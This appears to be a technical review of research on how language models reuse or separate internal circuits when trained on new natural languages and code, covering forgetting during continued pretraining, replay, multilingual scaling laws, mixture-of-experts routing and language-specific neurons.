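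Such a test would also need a control for how much disturbance the middle layers can tolerate. Researchers could randomly change the adapted layers by the same amount that restoration changes them. If the random changes damaged the model's performance in the new language but restoration did not, the old layers would have to be contributing to that performance. If the model tolerated both equally well, the successful restoration would be weak evidence about which circuits the model uses.

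## When does language training damage abilities the model already had?

A model that reuses its existing circuits for Basque should keep its other abilities as it learns the language, and should be able to use them in Basque. In-context learning is a good ability to check because it isn't specific to one language and many tests of a new language depend on it.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

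In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model can answer "dirty" without an instruction to give opposites.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) links in-context learning to induction heads. If the sequence "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the model now reads "A" again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes another group, function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then insert the average into prompts with shuffled example answers. If the right answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task.

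A model that connects Basque words to its existing features could still need training before it can learn properly from Basque examples, even if it reuses the same function-vector heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied these heads in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with English prompts, prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. Patching between prompt formats identified the same heads, but the heads' output depended on the format. Adding the signal for "opposite" from English examples to a prompt ending in "salty →" raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The signal from French examples instead favoured the first syllables of French words for "sweet".

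### Training on Basque with and without English

Elhady and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, each of which made up at most about 0.03% of its original data. Each run lasted 10,000 steps and used either text entirely in the new language or a mix that included 20% English.

They measured perplexity in the new language and accuracy on multiple-choice exams written in that language, most of them with five worked examples in the prompt. A low exam score could mean that the model had learned too little Basque or that it could no longer learn from the examples. To distinguish between these explanations, they built Copain, a test that doesn't depend on any particular language. The prompt contains lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", and the model must infer that the answer is the largest number. Other tasks ask for the only even number or the first letter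 in the alphabet.

The 7B model's perplexity in Basque was similar whether it was trained with English (3.35) or without it (3.58). But the model trained with English scored 34.1% on the exams and 43.4% on Copain, compared with 28.9% and 20.1% for the model trained without it. Before training, Llama 2 had scored 27.4% on the exams and 44.7% on Copain.

Copying a random item from each list would score about 31% on Copain. The original model beat that by only 14 points, and the model trained without English scored well below it, which suggests that its answers often weren't on the list. Training without English also hurt accuracy on Basque maths problems, which require a written answer rather than a multiple-choice one. Accuracy fell from 2.4% to 1.9%, whereas training that included English raised it to 9.6%.

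Perplexity did not show any of this because it measures how well the model predicts ordinary Basque text, which looks quite different from a prompt made of exam questions or lists of numbers.

### The first thousand steps

Without English in the training data, Copain accuracy fell almost to zero in the first few steps, then recovered slowly and only partly. With English included, it declined slightly over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed nearly level. The two models' exam scores diverged only at around step 3,000, long after the sharp drop in Copain accuracy.

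Elhady and colleagues found an earlier sign of damage in the answer labels. When the training data contained no English, the model's perplexity on both right and wrong labels jumped at the same time as its Copain score collapsed. The model no longer predicted an answer in that format, right or wrong.

The weights' distance from the original model was also 7 times larger without English at step 100, and 15 times larger at step 1,000. A scaling argument in Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, suggests a reason. Adam, a widely used optimizer, takes steps of roughly equal size η. After t steps, the distance a weight has travelled is about

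ηt if the steps all point the same way, and η√t if their directions are random.

After 100 steps, movement in a consistent direction ends 10 times as far from the starting point as random movement, and after 1,000 steps about 32 times as far. The measured ratios of 7 and 15 would be consistent with Basque text alone pushing the model steadily in one direction, while English text keeps pushing it partly back.

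Elhady and colleagues also report that the first 10 steps of training without English changed the weights more than the entire run with English. This result is harder to accept because the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1,000 steps, so at step 10 it was only about 1% of its maximum.

*FOREVER* (2026) also points to an early critical period. It trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on a series of tasks and found that forgetting was about seven times faster early in training than later.

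### Three ways to prevent the collapse

Elhady and colleagues tested whether English was needed only during this early period, and whether limiting the weight changes could replace it. These are the results for Llama 2 7B in Basque:

| Training | Perplexity | Exams | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| 20% English throughout | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| English in the first 10% of steps only | 3.08 | 35.1% | 42.9% |
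| Basque only, with weight averaging | 2.98 | 34.9% | 42.7% |
| Basque only, with low-rank updates (LoRA) | 3.68 | 28.0% | 39.6% |

Including English text only at the start of training worked as well as including it throughout. The model didn't collapse when the English text stopped, even though the learning rate was at its peak. This supports the explanation that the sudden change of language causes the collapse, and that a model already adapted to Basque no longer needs English text.

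Weight averaging pulls the model back towards its recent past. For Basque, the published rule after each step is

new weights = 0.92 × previous weights + 0.08 × updated weights.

This result is hard to explain, because the rule shrinks every update to 8% of its size, which should have nearly the same effect as lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.000008. But a learning rate of 0.00001 gave a perplexity of 8.29 and a Copain accuracy of only 29.4%. Either the code did something that the formula leaves out, or the runs differed in another way. Until that is clear, the result is weak evidence about why averaging helps.

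LoRA preserved most of the model's in-context learning but hardly improved its exam score. Elhady and colleagues conclude that LoRA restricted the weights too much for the model to learn Basque. But the model's perplexity on Basque was almost as good as after full training on Basque alone. Predicting Basque well and preserving in-context learning were therefore not enough for the model to answer the exam questions.

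English text may help the model learn Basque as well as protect the abilities it already had. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites Kotha and Liang's finding that replaying general text can make training on a new task up to 2.06 times as data-efficient.

### Why did Llama 3.1 lose so little?

The benefit of including English in training varied greatly between models and languages. Each cell of the table gives figures for the original model, the model trained with English and the model trained without it, in that order.

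| Model and language | Exams | Copain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 27.4 / 34.1 / 28.9% | 44.7 / 43.4 / 20.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 29.5 / 42.5 / 35.2% | 49.2 / 47.8 / 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 42.3 / 55.8 / 54.8% | 41.3 / 42.0 / 41.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 42.2 / 49.4 / 46.0% | 51.9 / 50.2 / 43.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 32.5 / 34.3 / 32.7% | 44.7 / 32.6 / 23.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 26.7 / 30.8 / 26.9% | 44.7 / 30.8 / 27.3% |

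Leaving out English lowered Llama 3.1's scores by only 0.9 points on both the exams and Copain. Elhady and colleagues attribute this to the model's better starting knowledge of Basque, which made the change of language less abrupt. The comparison with Llama 2 supports this explanation, but the comparison with Gemma 2 doesn't. Gemma 2 began with almost the same exam score as Llama 3.1 and still lost 8 points on Copain without English.

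Indonesian is also hard to explain this way. Llama 2 had seen at least six times as much Indonesian as Basque, but its Copain score fell to the level of random copying even when the training included English. (The paper gives 30.79% for both tests in that run, so one of the figures may be an error.) The exam score rose by 4 points, a further sign that scores on the two tests don't always move together.

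Size can't explain the difference either, since the 13B version of Llama 2 lost 20 points on Copain. Spare capacity can't explain it, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 on far more text per parameter than Llama 2, which should have left Llama 3.1 less room for new information. Starting knowledge probably helps, but something else about Llama 3.1 must matter too. Training Llama 3.1 on a language it knows as poorly as Llama 2 knew Basque would show how much these other factors matter.

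### Replay in longer runs and newer models

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* tested replay with far more data, training models of up to 6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order. For a 560-million-parameter model, the final loss across the three languages was about 3.3 (a perplexity of 27) without replay and 3.0 (a perplexity of 20) when half of each batch was old text. Making 25% of each batch old text used computing power better than enlarging the model did, but raising the share to 50% did not.

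The same study tried a method related to weight averaging that keeps only a tenth of the change in the weights over every 500 batches. Adding it to replay reduced forgetting further. Without replay, models still forgot a great deal as the number of languages grew from three to five. Averaging may therefore be able to replace English data when a model learns one new language, as in the Basque experiment, but not when it learns a long series of them.

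The timing of replay may also depend on what it is meant to protect. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that chooses old text according to how much the model has forgotten. The share of replay increased as forgetting appeared during training, and the replay came mainly from the sources most vulnerable to forgetting. Including English in the first 10% of training steps may be enough to preserve in-context learning, while knowledge that fades gradually needs replay later as well.

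Newer models can lose abilities even when they already know the language they are being trained on. Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Reading the News*, trained Ministral 3, which already handled Swedish well, on millions of Swedish news articles. Without replay, the 3B model's average score on newsroom tasks fell from 39.7 to 37.0. When replayed code, English and general Swedish text each made up 10% of the data, the score rose to 41.5. With English and general Swedish but no code, it was only 39.0, so the choice of replay text mattered.

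With replay, the 8B model improved from 41.6 to 44.1 on newsroom tasks but fell from 58.7 to 45.9 on a general Swedish benchmark. With LoRA, the Swedish score fell only to 57.4, and the newsroom score was slightly higher, at 44.5. Low-rank updates had no visible disadvantage here, perhaps because the model needed to learn a style and some facts rather than a language.

LoRA and its variants had greater drawbacks in other studies. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested one variant, AdaLoRA, on OLMo 2 7B. It preserved English chat and instruction-following better than full training did but, unlike full training, did not improve translation into the new languages. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model on mathematical text, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full training.

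Marek and colleagues also found that replay can fail if the replayed text is unfamiliar to the model. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and replayed text from another model's training data. Ordinary next-token training on that text made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model had to learn it as well as Verilog. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. The penalty was less effective in small models with little spare capacity, a limit that also matters when one model has to learn many languages.

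### Were the circuits lost or only suppressed?

The Basque experiment provides behavioural evidence for reuse. When the training data included English, exam accuracy jumped by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, as might be expected if the model had by then learned enough Basque to apply an older skill to it. Without English, the skill was damaged and accuracy did not jump.

Elhady and colleagues measured behaviour and weights but did not trace circuits, so it is unclear how training on Basque alone damaged in-context learning. The training may have overwritten the heads behind this ability, or it may have left them intact but changed their inputs or stopped their output from affecting the answer.

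Luo and colleagues show that a model can stop using an ability long before losing it. They trained an 8-layer model on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before its internal representations of French began to deteriorate, which happened after about 100 steps. It recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much more slowly afterward.

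In experiments with an artificial grammar, the time until the model stopped producing the old patterns was inversely proportional to the learning rate η, and the time until it lost the representations was inversely proportional to η². Halving the learning rate should double the first time and quadruple the second. The early collapse on Copain looks like the faster kind of forgetting, in which the model stops producing the old patterns. But the Basque training continued for thousands of steps, so slower damage to the representations could have followed.

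Some forgetting arises in the output matrix rather than in the circuits that feed it. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay. A token that never appears in the Korean text still receives a tiny push at every position, always towards a lower score. Adam then enlarges it:

step = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. If the gradient is tiny but always has the same sign, m and √v are about equal in size, so the step is nearly as large as for a strong gradient. This can gradually make English words less likely, even if the model still computes everything needed to choose them.

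Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models without reducing how much Korean they learned. Forgetting was measured as the rise in loss on English text and code. Freezing comparable input embeddings had almost no effect. Raising the optimizer's ε for the output matrix alone, which shrinks the small but persistent updates to these weights, removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models of up to 12 billion parameters. Undoing the weights' drift after training removed less than 5% of the forgetting, because the rest of the output matrix had already adjusted to it.

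This could explain part of the damage in the Basque experiment, particularly the sudden rise in perplexity on answer labels. It fits the Indonesian results less well. Indonesian uses the same alphabet and digits as Copain, but accuracy fell even when the training data included English. Han and colleagues also measured text prediction rather than in-context learning, and roughly half of the forgetting they observed had other causes.

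Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by taking the Basque-only model just after its collapse and training it on English for a few steps. If Copain accuracy recovered immediately, the circuits had probably survived. They could also copy the original model's function-vector signals into the collapsed model. If that restored the right answers, the problem would be in producing those signals, not in turning them into an answer.

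## Does limited capacity push languages onto separate machinery?

A multilingual model has to fit all its languages into a fixed number of parameters. Beyond some point, each added language makes the model worse at the others, a loss known as the curse of multilinguality. One possible cause is that each language occupies its own part of the network, so a new one leaves less room for the rest. The loss could also occur if languages share circuits but place conflicting demands on them.

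### Measuring the curse

The idea goes back to Conneau and colleagues, who introduced XLM-R, a model of 100 languages, in 2020. According to *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023), Conneau's team trained on five sets of languages and found that including too many hurt performance in each language. One later study suggested that the actual cause was poor tokenization in multilingual models, and another found that languages with little text benefited from training alongside others.

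Chang and colleagues tried to settle this question with more than 8,400 small multilingual models covering 252 languages. For each language they tested, they kept its tokenizer fixed and added text in other languages without removing any of its own, so neither worse tokenization nor less text could explain a drop in performance. They expressed each result as the amount of text a single-language model of the same size would need to do equally well.

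For languages with 1 million tokens of text, adding text in ten similar languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the original language in the largest models (about 45 million parameters), and 12% in the smallest. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion tokens in other languages hurt as much as removing 63% of the original text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest. The smaller models gained less and lost more, which is consistent with a shortage of capacity.

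More surprisingly, for languages with plenty of text, similar languages did slightly more damage than dissimilar ones. This makes more sense if similar languages compete for the same circuits than if each language takes up its own space, in which case similarity shouldn't increase the damage. For example, Dutch might interfere with a circuit for English word order that Japanese wouldn't affect.

### How much does a model have to grow?

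Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied the curse in models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on between 1 and 50 languages. They fitted this equation to the loss in each language:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in the language being tested. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. A and B set the size of the other two terms, and α and β set how quickly those terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The exponent φ describes how adding languages increases the demand on capacity, and ψ describes how it changes the amount of text needed in each language. The equation assumes equal amounts of text from every language.

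The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Doubling the number of languages therefore raises the capacity term by 8% (2^0.11 = 1.08) and lowers the data term by 3%. The decrease in the data term is positive transfer, in which text in one language partly substitutes for text in another.

Doubling the number of languages while keeping the loss in each one unchanged takes the least compute when parameters are multiplied by 2^(φ/α) and tokens per language by 2^(ψ/β). Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in a later article also called *ATLAS*, put these factors at 1.18 and 0.83. Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters and learns ten languages from 10 billion tokens each. With twenty languages, it needs 2.36 billion parameters and 8.3 billion tokens per language, so the total rises from 100 to 166 billion tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times total tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.96.

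If the languages shared nothing, each would have N/K parameters to itself. The capacity term would then be A·(K/N)^α, so φ would equal α, and a model would have to double in size to hold twice as many languages. The published growth factor implies an α of about 0.46, so φ is only about a quarter of α. Most of the capacity in these models therefore seems to serve more than one language. This evidence is indirect because the equation describes losses, not circuits, but it is hard to reconcile with separate machinery for each language.

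*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) hypothesises instead that language families do not affect each other, so the loss for each depends only on its share of the training data. Longpre and colleagues tested a law of this form on language mixtures held out from fitting, and it explained 70% of the variation in loss. A more detailed version of their own law, with separate terms for the influence of other languages, explained 82%.

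### Saving parameters or avoiding conflict

Scarce capacity creates two opposed pressures. It leaves little room for duplicate circuits, which favours sharing. But French and Chinese text may call for different changes to the same weights, which favours separation. If a model takes a small training step of size η on French text, the loss on Chinese text changes by about

ΔL_Chinese ≈ −η · (g_French · g_Chinese)

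where each g is the gradient of that language's loss. When the gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and French training also helps Chinese. When they point in opposed directions, French training does harm, which is interference. If the two languages depended on entirely separate weights, the product would be zero. Interference of this kind is therefore a sign that languages share weights, even though it gives training a reason to move them apart.

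Longpre and colleagues measured interference between pairs of languages by training models with 2 billion parameters on one language or on two in equal parts. Their score compares d, the tokens the single-language model used (42 billion), with d₂, the total the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss:

score = (2d − d₂) / d

A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed the same amount of text in the tested language, and so twice as much in total. If it needed 100 billion tokens, the score would be −0.38. The average was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, although the researchers estimated most of the scores from other training runs. Interference was the normal result at this size, even between languages that share a script.

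The two pressures imply different effects of model size. If models share circuits mainly to save parameters, duplicate circuits should become more common as models grow and have room for them. If conflict drives languages apart, larger models should have less need to separate them, because they have more dimensions for making changes that don't interfere with each other. The second prediction is less definite, since a larger model also has more room to separate whatever still conflicts.

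In larger models, Longpre and colleagues found less interference between badly matched languages, such as English and Chinese, and slightly more benefit between well-matched ones, such as Spanish and Portuguese. The drop in interference fits both predictions, because duplicate circuits wouldn't interfere with each other either. Measurements of sharing are more informative. Lindsey and colleagues found more overlap between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which shared middle layers became more evident as models got larger and were trained more.

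The greater sharing in larger models counts against saving parameters as the main reason for sharing. A shared circuit is also trained on text from every language, an advantage that needn't shrink as models grow. But the larger models probably also had more or better training. Gidi and colleagues saw sharing increase during training in a model of fixed size, so size alone may not explain the trend.

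### Watching languages separate in mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same feed-forward blocks, so separation is hard to see. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these blocks with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. A router, which is a small matrix W, gives every expert a score:

g = W h

Here h is the token's representation. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights a_i that sum to one, and adds up the experts' outputs:

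output = Σ a_i · f_i(h), over the k chosen experts

OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per token. Researchers can count how often each expert handles Swahili and English tokens. These counts leave out attention, which all tokens share. Developers also usually penalise uneven use of the experts during training, which can produce redundant experts.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues ran translations of the same passages through four such models. The models routed other languages to very different experts from English in the first and last layers and to more similar ones in the middle, as studies of language-specific neurons would suggest. In most of the models, the better a model understood a language, the more closely its middle-layer routing matched its routing for English. Routing for Bambara, which the models barely understand, hardly converged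 with routing for English at any depth.

Differences in routing don't show that a language needs its own experts. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether languages need them by blocking language-exclusive experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They counted an expert as exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of the expert's use across the languages studied. The table gives accuracy on maths problems after they blocked the Swahili or Bengali experts in some layers.

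| Layers with blocked experts | Swahili experts blocked: Swahili | Swahili experts blocked: other languages | Bengali experts blocked: Bengali | Bengali experts blocked: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 88.7% | 84.8% | 84.5% |
| Early | 6.8% | 87.1% | 53.6% | 81.8% |
| Middle | 48.0% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Late | 20.4% | 90.1% | 72.4% | 83.1% |

This is unusually direct evidence of separate components. When Swahili's exclusive experts in the early layers were blocked, the model could hardly solve a problem in Swahili, yet the other languages lost less than two points. The small effect in the middle layers is less conclusive, because those layers had fewer exclusive experts to block. But the number of blocked experts can't fully explain the results, since English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts, yet English never lost more than 0.8 points and Chinese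 never more than 5.6. Other experts could apparently replace the blocked ones for English, the language most likely to have spares.

Separate components may be an extension of existing machinery rather than parallel machinery. For example, an expert in an early layer might join fragments of Swahili words, a job that no other language requires.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues came closer to testing for duplicates, such as separate sets of experts for arithmetic in English and in Swahili. They identified the middle-layer experts that a model used for English maths, then raised those experts' routing scores when the model worked in other languages. Average accuracy outside English rose from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS-20B, from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3 and from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE. In GPT-OSS-20B, Swahili accuracy rose from 52.4% to 62.0%. English maths experts evidently work on Swahili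 problems too, and the model may do worse in Swahili because it fails to use them. They adjusted the method for each model, which may exaggerate the smaller gains, but making the same change even slightly outside the middle layers reduced performance.

### What continued pretraining does to the routes

These models learned their languages together, whereas OLMoE first learned almost entirely from English. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* followed OLMoE through further training on 35 billion tokens, divided equally between English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. The researchers expected the languages to separate as training went on.

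The languages mostly did not move onto separate machinery. At the start, English used a broad set of experts in the final layer, while the six other languages used much the same small set, different from English's. Further training spread those six languages over more experts. Differences between languages stayed about the same in the middle layers and grew mainly in the final ones. This is roughly what we would expect if the model kept its shared middle layers and learned to write in more languages.

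Even in the final layers, routing depended more on a language's tokens than on its family. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their vocabulary in OLMoE's tokenizer, and the model routed them similarly. English and Dutch are both Germanic but share only about 9%, and the model routed them differently. Some experts that seem to specialize in a language may instead specialize in certain strings of letters.

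The researchers then used these routes to teach the model six more languages, with about 300 million tokens of each. To teach it Marathi, for example, they trained only the experts in the last two layers that were most specific to Hindi, along with the routers. They repeated this with other selections of experts and tested whether the model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

| What they trained | Average accuracy |
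|---|---|
| Nothing further | 76.9% |
| Random experts | 73.8% |
| Experts specific to the related language | 78.7% |
| The 20 most specific experts in each layer | 77.7% |
| Specific experts plus five widely shared ones per layer | 83.6% |
| The whole model | 89.7% |

Adding a few shared experts helped far more than adding more specific ones, so the gain didn't come only from training more parameters. Learning Marathi seems to require changes to components that serve every language, so these results give little support for a separate Marathi pathway. Training the whole model still worked best, and reading comprehension stayed near chance with every method, so the selected experts captured only part of what the model had to learn.

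A sudden change of language could also disrupt the router. In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) trained models on 400 billion tokens of English and then 200 billion of German or program code. They measured the largest share of tokens that any one expert received. Their model with 31 selectable experts used three of them for each token, so an even split would send each expert 3/31 of the tokens, or 9.7%.

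When training switched abruptly from English to German, the load imbalance between experts jumped in models that used a penalty to keep it low, but it recovered within 500 steps, even without replay. With 40% replay, the German model matched one trained from scratch on both languages, using a third of the compute.

An even load on pure German text implies that the model used all its experts for German rather than reserving a few. But the load-balancing penalty pushes training towards an even load. If a batch mixes German and English, a model can satisfy the penalty while sending each language to different experts. How far languages separate in these models may therefore depend on how developers mix the training batches, as well as on capacity.

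### Giving each language its own model

Developers can also impose separation from the start. In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) made copies of XGLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each copy on different languages. Each copy, called an expert, is a whole model and doesn't exchange updates with the others, so one copy's languages can't interfere with another's.

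With a total of 21 billion training tokens, eight copies with two languages each reached an average perplexity of 11.77, compared with 12.68 for a single model trained on all sixteen languages, and perplexity fell for every language. However, the eight copies have 13.6 billion parameters between them, so the comparison holds compute equal but not capacity, and we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing interference. Every copy also trained on the same number of tokens, so languages with small corpora may have received more training than in the joint model.

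Sixteen copies of the model with one language each had twice as many parameters in total as the eight bilingual copies and no interference from other languages, but they did worse in 15 of the 16 languages. The exception was Swahili, which the researchers' method had paired with Vietnamese, a distant language. A well-chosen partner language therefore helps even when parameters are not scarce.

Copies also made it easier to add languages. Blevins and colleagues took the copy that knew Turkish and trained it on Turkish and Azerbaijani, which gave a perplexity of 32.7 in Azerbaijani. A joint model trained on four new languages and their partners did worse, at 65.7. For Polish, the two methods were much closer, at 16.6 and 17.7. The original copies did not change, so the system forgot nothing.

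The advantage of inherited circuits may not last. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on one language with models that started from a checkpoint trained on over 400 languages. Starting from the checkpoint gave models a head start, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers don't explain why. Perhaps the other languages had separate circuits that kept taking up capacity, or perhaps the languages shared circuits that were a compromise further training couldn't fully undo.

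### What would show parallel circuits?

A model that performs worse after learning more languages has not necessarily built parallel circuits for them. Ahuja and Blevins's jointly trained Gemma lost much more reading comprehension than their models for single language families did, but restoring six of its original layers recovered over half of the loss. Damage to shared layers explains this better than a lack of capacity for separate ones.

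To test whether limited capacity causes separation, researchers could train models of several sizes on 5, 10, 20 and 40 languages, keeping the tokenizer and the amount of text per language fixed. They could then trace the circuits for one task, such as subject–verb agreement, in two languages that every model learned. Low overlap alone would be weak evidence of separate machinery, so they should also ablate each language's circuit and check that performance drops only in that language.

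If this pattern became stronger as languages were added to a model of fixed size, scarce capacity would be causing the languages to use separate circuits. If it became stronger as the model grew and the languages stayed the same, the duplicates would be the result of spare capacity. The researchers could also compare the two languages' gradients on each circuit's weights during training. Strongly opposed gradients that fell to zero just as the circuits separated would be good evidence that interference caused the split.

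## Does training on code use the circuits that serve ordinary text?

Meta made Code Llama, a model for writing programs, by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, most of them code. Llama 2's original training data already included some code. The additional training used about 71 tokens per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter version, which is more than enough data to build new circuits.

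A model may not need new circuits for code. Python's grammar is unlike English grammar, but its keywords, variable names and comments are mostly English words. Code and ordinary text also involve some similar tasks. To predict what a program prints, a model has to track which value each variable holds, much as it has to track which object is in which box in a story.

### English words on the way to Python

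Wu and colleagues tested their semantic hub hypothesis on code by applying the logit lens to Llama 2 as it processed short Python programs. Across 6,923 commas between list items, as in `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`, the middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than the token that came next, as though the model were continuing a list in an English sentence. They gave "or" and "not" lower probabilities than "and", so they weren't simply favouring short English words.

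The researchers found a similar pattern at 540 points where a program passes a value to a function. In `range(0, 10)`, for example, the role of the 0 is "start". The early and middle layers favoured the name of the role, and only the final layers favoured the value.

To test whether these words affect the output, the researchers took 159 calls that give `range` only an end point. At the opening bracket, they added the output vector for "start" to the residual stream and subtracted the one for "end". At the most effective strength, 67% of the calls changed to the form `range(0, end)`. The difference between the vectors for two English words can therefore change the structure of the code that Llama 2 writes.

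But "start" and "end" are also common variable names, and "and" is a Python keyword. Llama 2 could have learned these associations from code, in which case they don't show that code uses circuits learned from prose. The best evidence for a hub in natural languages is that translations have similar activations, and this evidence is missing for code. Wu and colleagues considered pairing functions with their English descriptions, but found the match too loose to produce similar representations.

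In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Code Llama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate 581 programs between seven programming languages, a task that doesn't require English. They sorted the ten most probable tokens at each layer into English words and programming keywords. Neither group had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. From about layer 15, both became more probable than the correct token, then declined. English words were the most common, followed by keywords of the language the model was writing.

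When Code Llama translated a Java loop into Rust, its intermediate predictions included "interval", "until" and "ten". None of these words belonged in the answer, because Rust's syntax for a range is two dots.

The ranking of languages is less reliable than these examples, because an English dictionary contains far more words than any list of keywords. C++ and C#, which ranked just after the output language, have some of the longest keyword lists.

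### Neurons for particular programming languages

Kargaran and colleagues also looked for language-specific neurons, using Tang and colleagues' entropy score on English and 11 programming languages. In both models, switching off neurons specific to English had little effect on code. English prose therefore seems to depend on some neurons that matter little for code.

In Llama 3.1, switching off one language's neurons mainly harmed performance in that language, except for languages very similar to others, such as Java and C#. In Code Llama, only switching off the English neurons had a clearly selective effect. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, and Llama 3.1 had more of them there than Code Llama did.

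Comparing Code Llama with Llama 3.1 can't show that further training on code made Code Llama's neurons more general, because Code Llama comes from Llama 2, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 separately on 15 trillion tokens of text and code. Kargaran and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. Comparing Code Llama with Llama 2 would be a much better test.

The entropy score may also miss important neurons. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found that switching off the neurons it assigned to Java raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on Java problems from 49.4% to 51.5%. They proposed a score that also measures a neuron's influence on the model's predictions:

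score of neuron n for a language = average of |a_n| · |∂loss/∂a_n| over programs in that language

Here a_n is the neuron's activation. A neuron that is strongly active but hardly affects the loss gets a low score. The researchers called a neuron specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other, and kept the highest-scoring neurons. The table shows the share of programming problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved within three attempts after the researchers switched off different sets of neurons.

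| Neurons switched off | Number | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.3% | 40.9% | 49.4% | 47.6% | 34.8% |
| Python | 4,656 | 7.9% | 9.2% | 36.6% | 29.3% | 26.8% |
| C++ | 2,290 | 48.2% | 31.1% | 31.7% | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| Go | 315 | 44.5% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 38.4% | 4.3% |
| General | 12,087 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 12,087 | 21.3% | 12.4% | 16.5% | 14.6% | 8.0% |

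Just 315 neurons were essential for Go but not for Java or Python. Losing the neurons for Go's syntax could be enough to cause the collapse in Go performance, because a single syntax error can make a program fail. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has separate circuits for solving problems in Go. A model that adds syntax neurons to a shared problem-solving circuit would be extending that circuit.

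The Python neurons were almost as important for JavaScript as for Python. In a larger model specialised for code, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, switching off the Python neurons cut Python success from 76.8% to 43.9% but barely changed JavaScript success, which went from 98.2% to 97.0%. The extent to which two programming languages share neurons evidently varies between models.

The general neurons are the most relevant to whether code and ordinary text share circuits, but these ablations measured only code generation. The 12,087 neurons might encode programming ideas such as loops, or they might be needed for any text. Measuring the model's perplexity on English prose with these neurons switched off would help distinguish the two possibilities.

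Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on Python, updating only the modules that contained Python neurons, about 0.5% of the weights. The model's success rate in Python rose from 36% to 46% on another set of problems, but its success rate in Go fell from 48% to 38%. Training on one programming language can make a model worse at another even when the training changes very few weights, probably because each module also contains neurons with other uses.

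### Which layers handle code?

Yin and colleagues describe a band of "concept layers" that represent what a program does rather than how it is written. To find these layers, they compared activations for programs, copies with randomly named variables, and equivalent programs in other programming languages. They also trained a simple classifier to identify each token's grammatical role from the activations. In layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent programs had highly similar activations and the classifier performed worst. In Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the band was layers 31 to 43.

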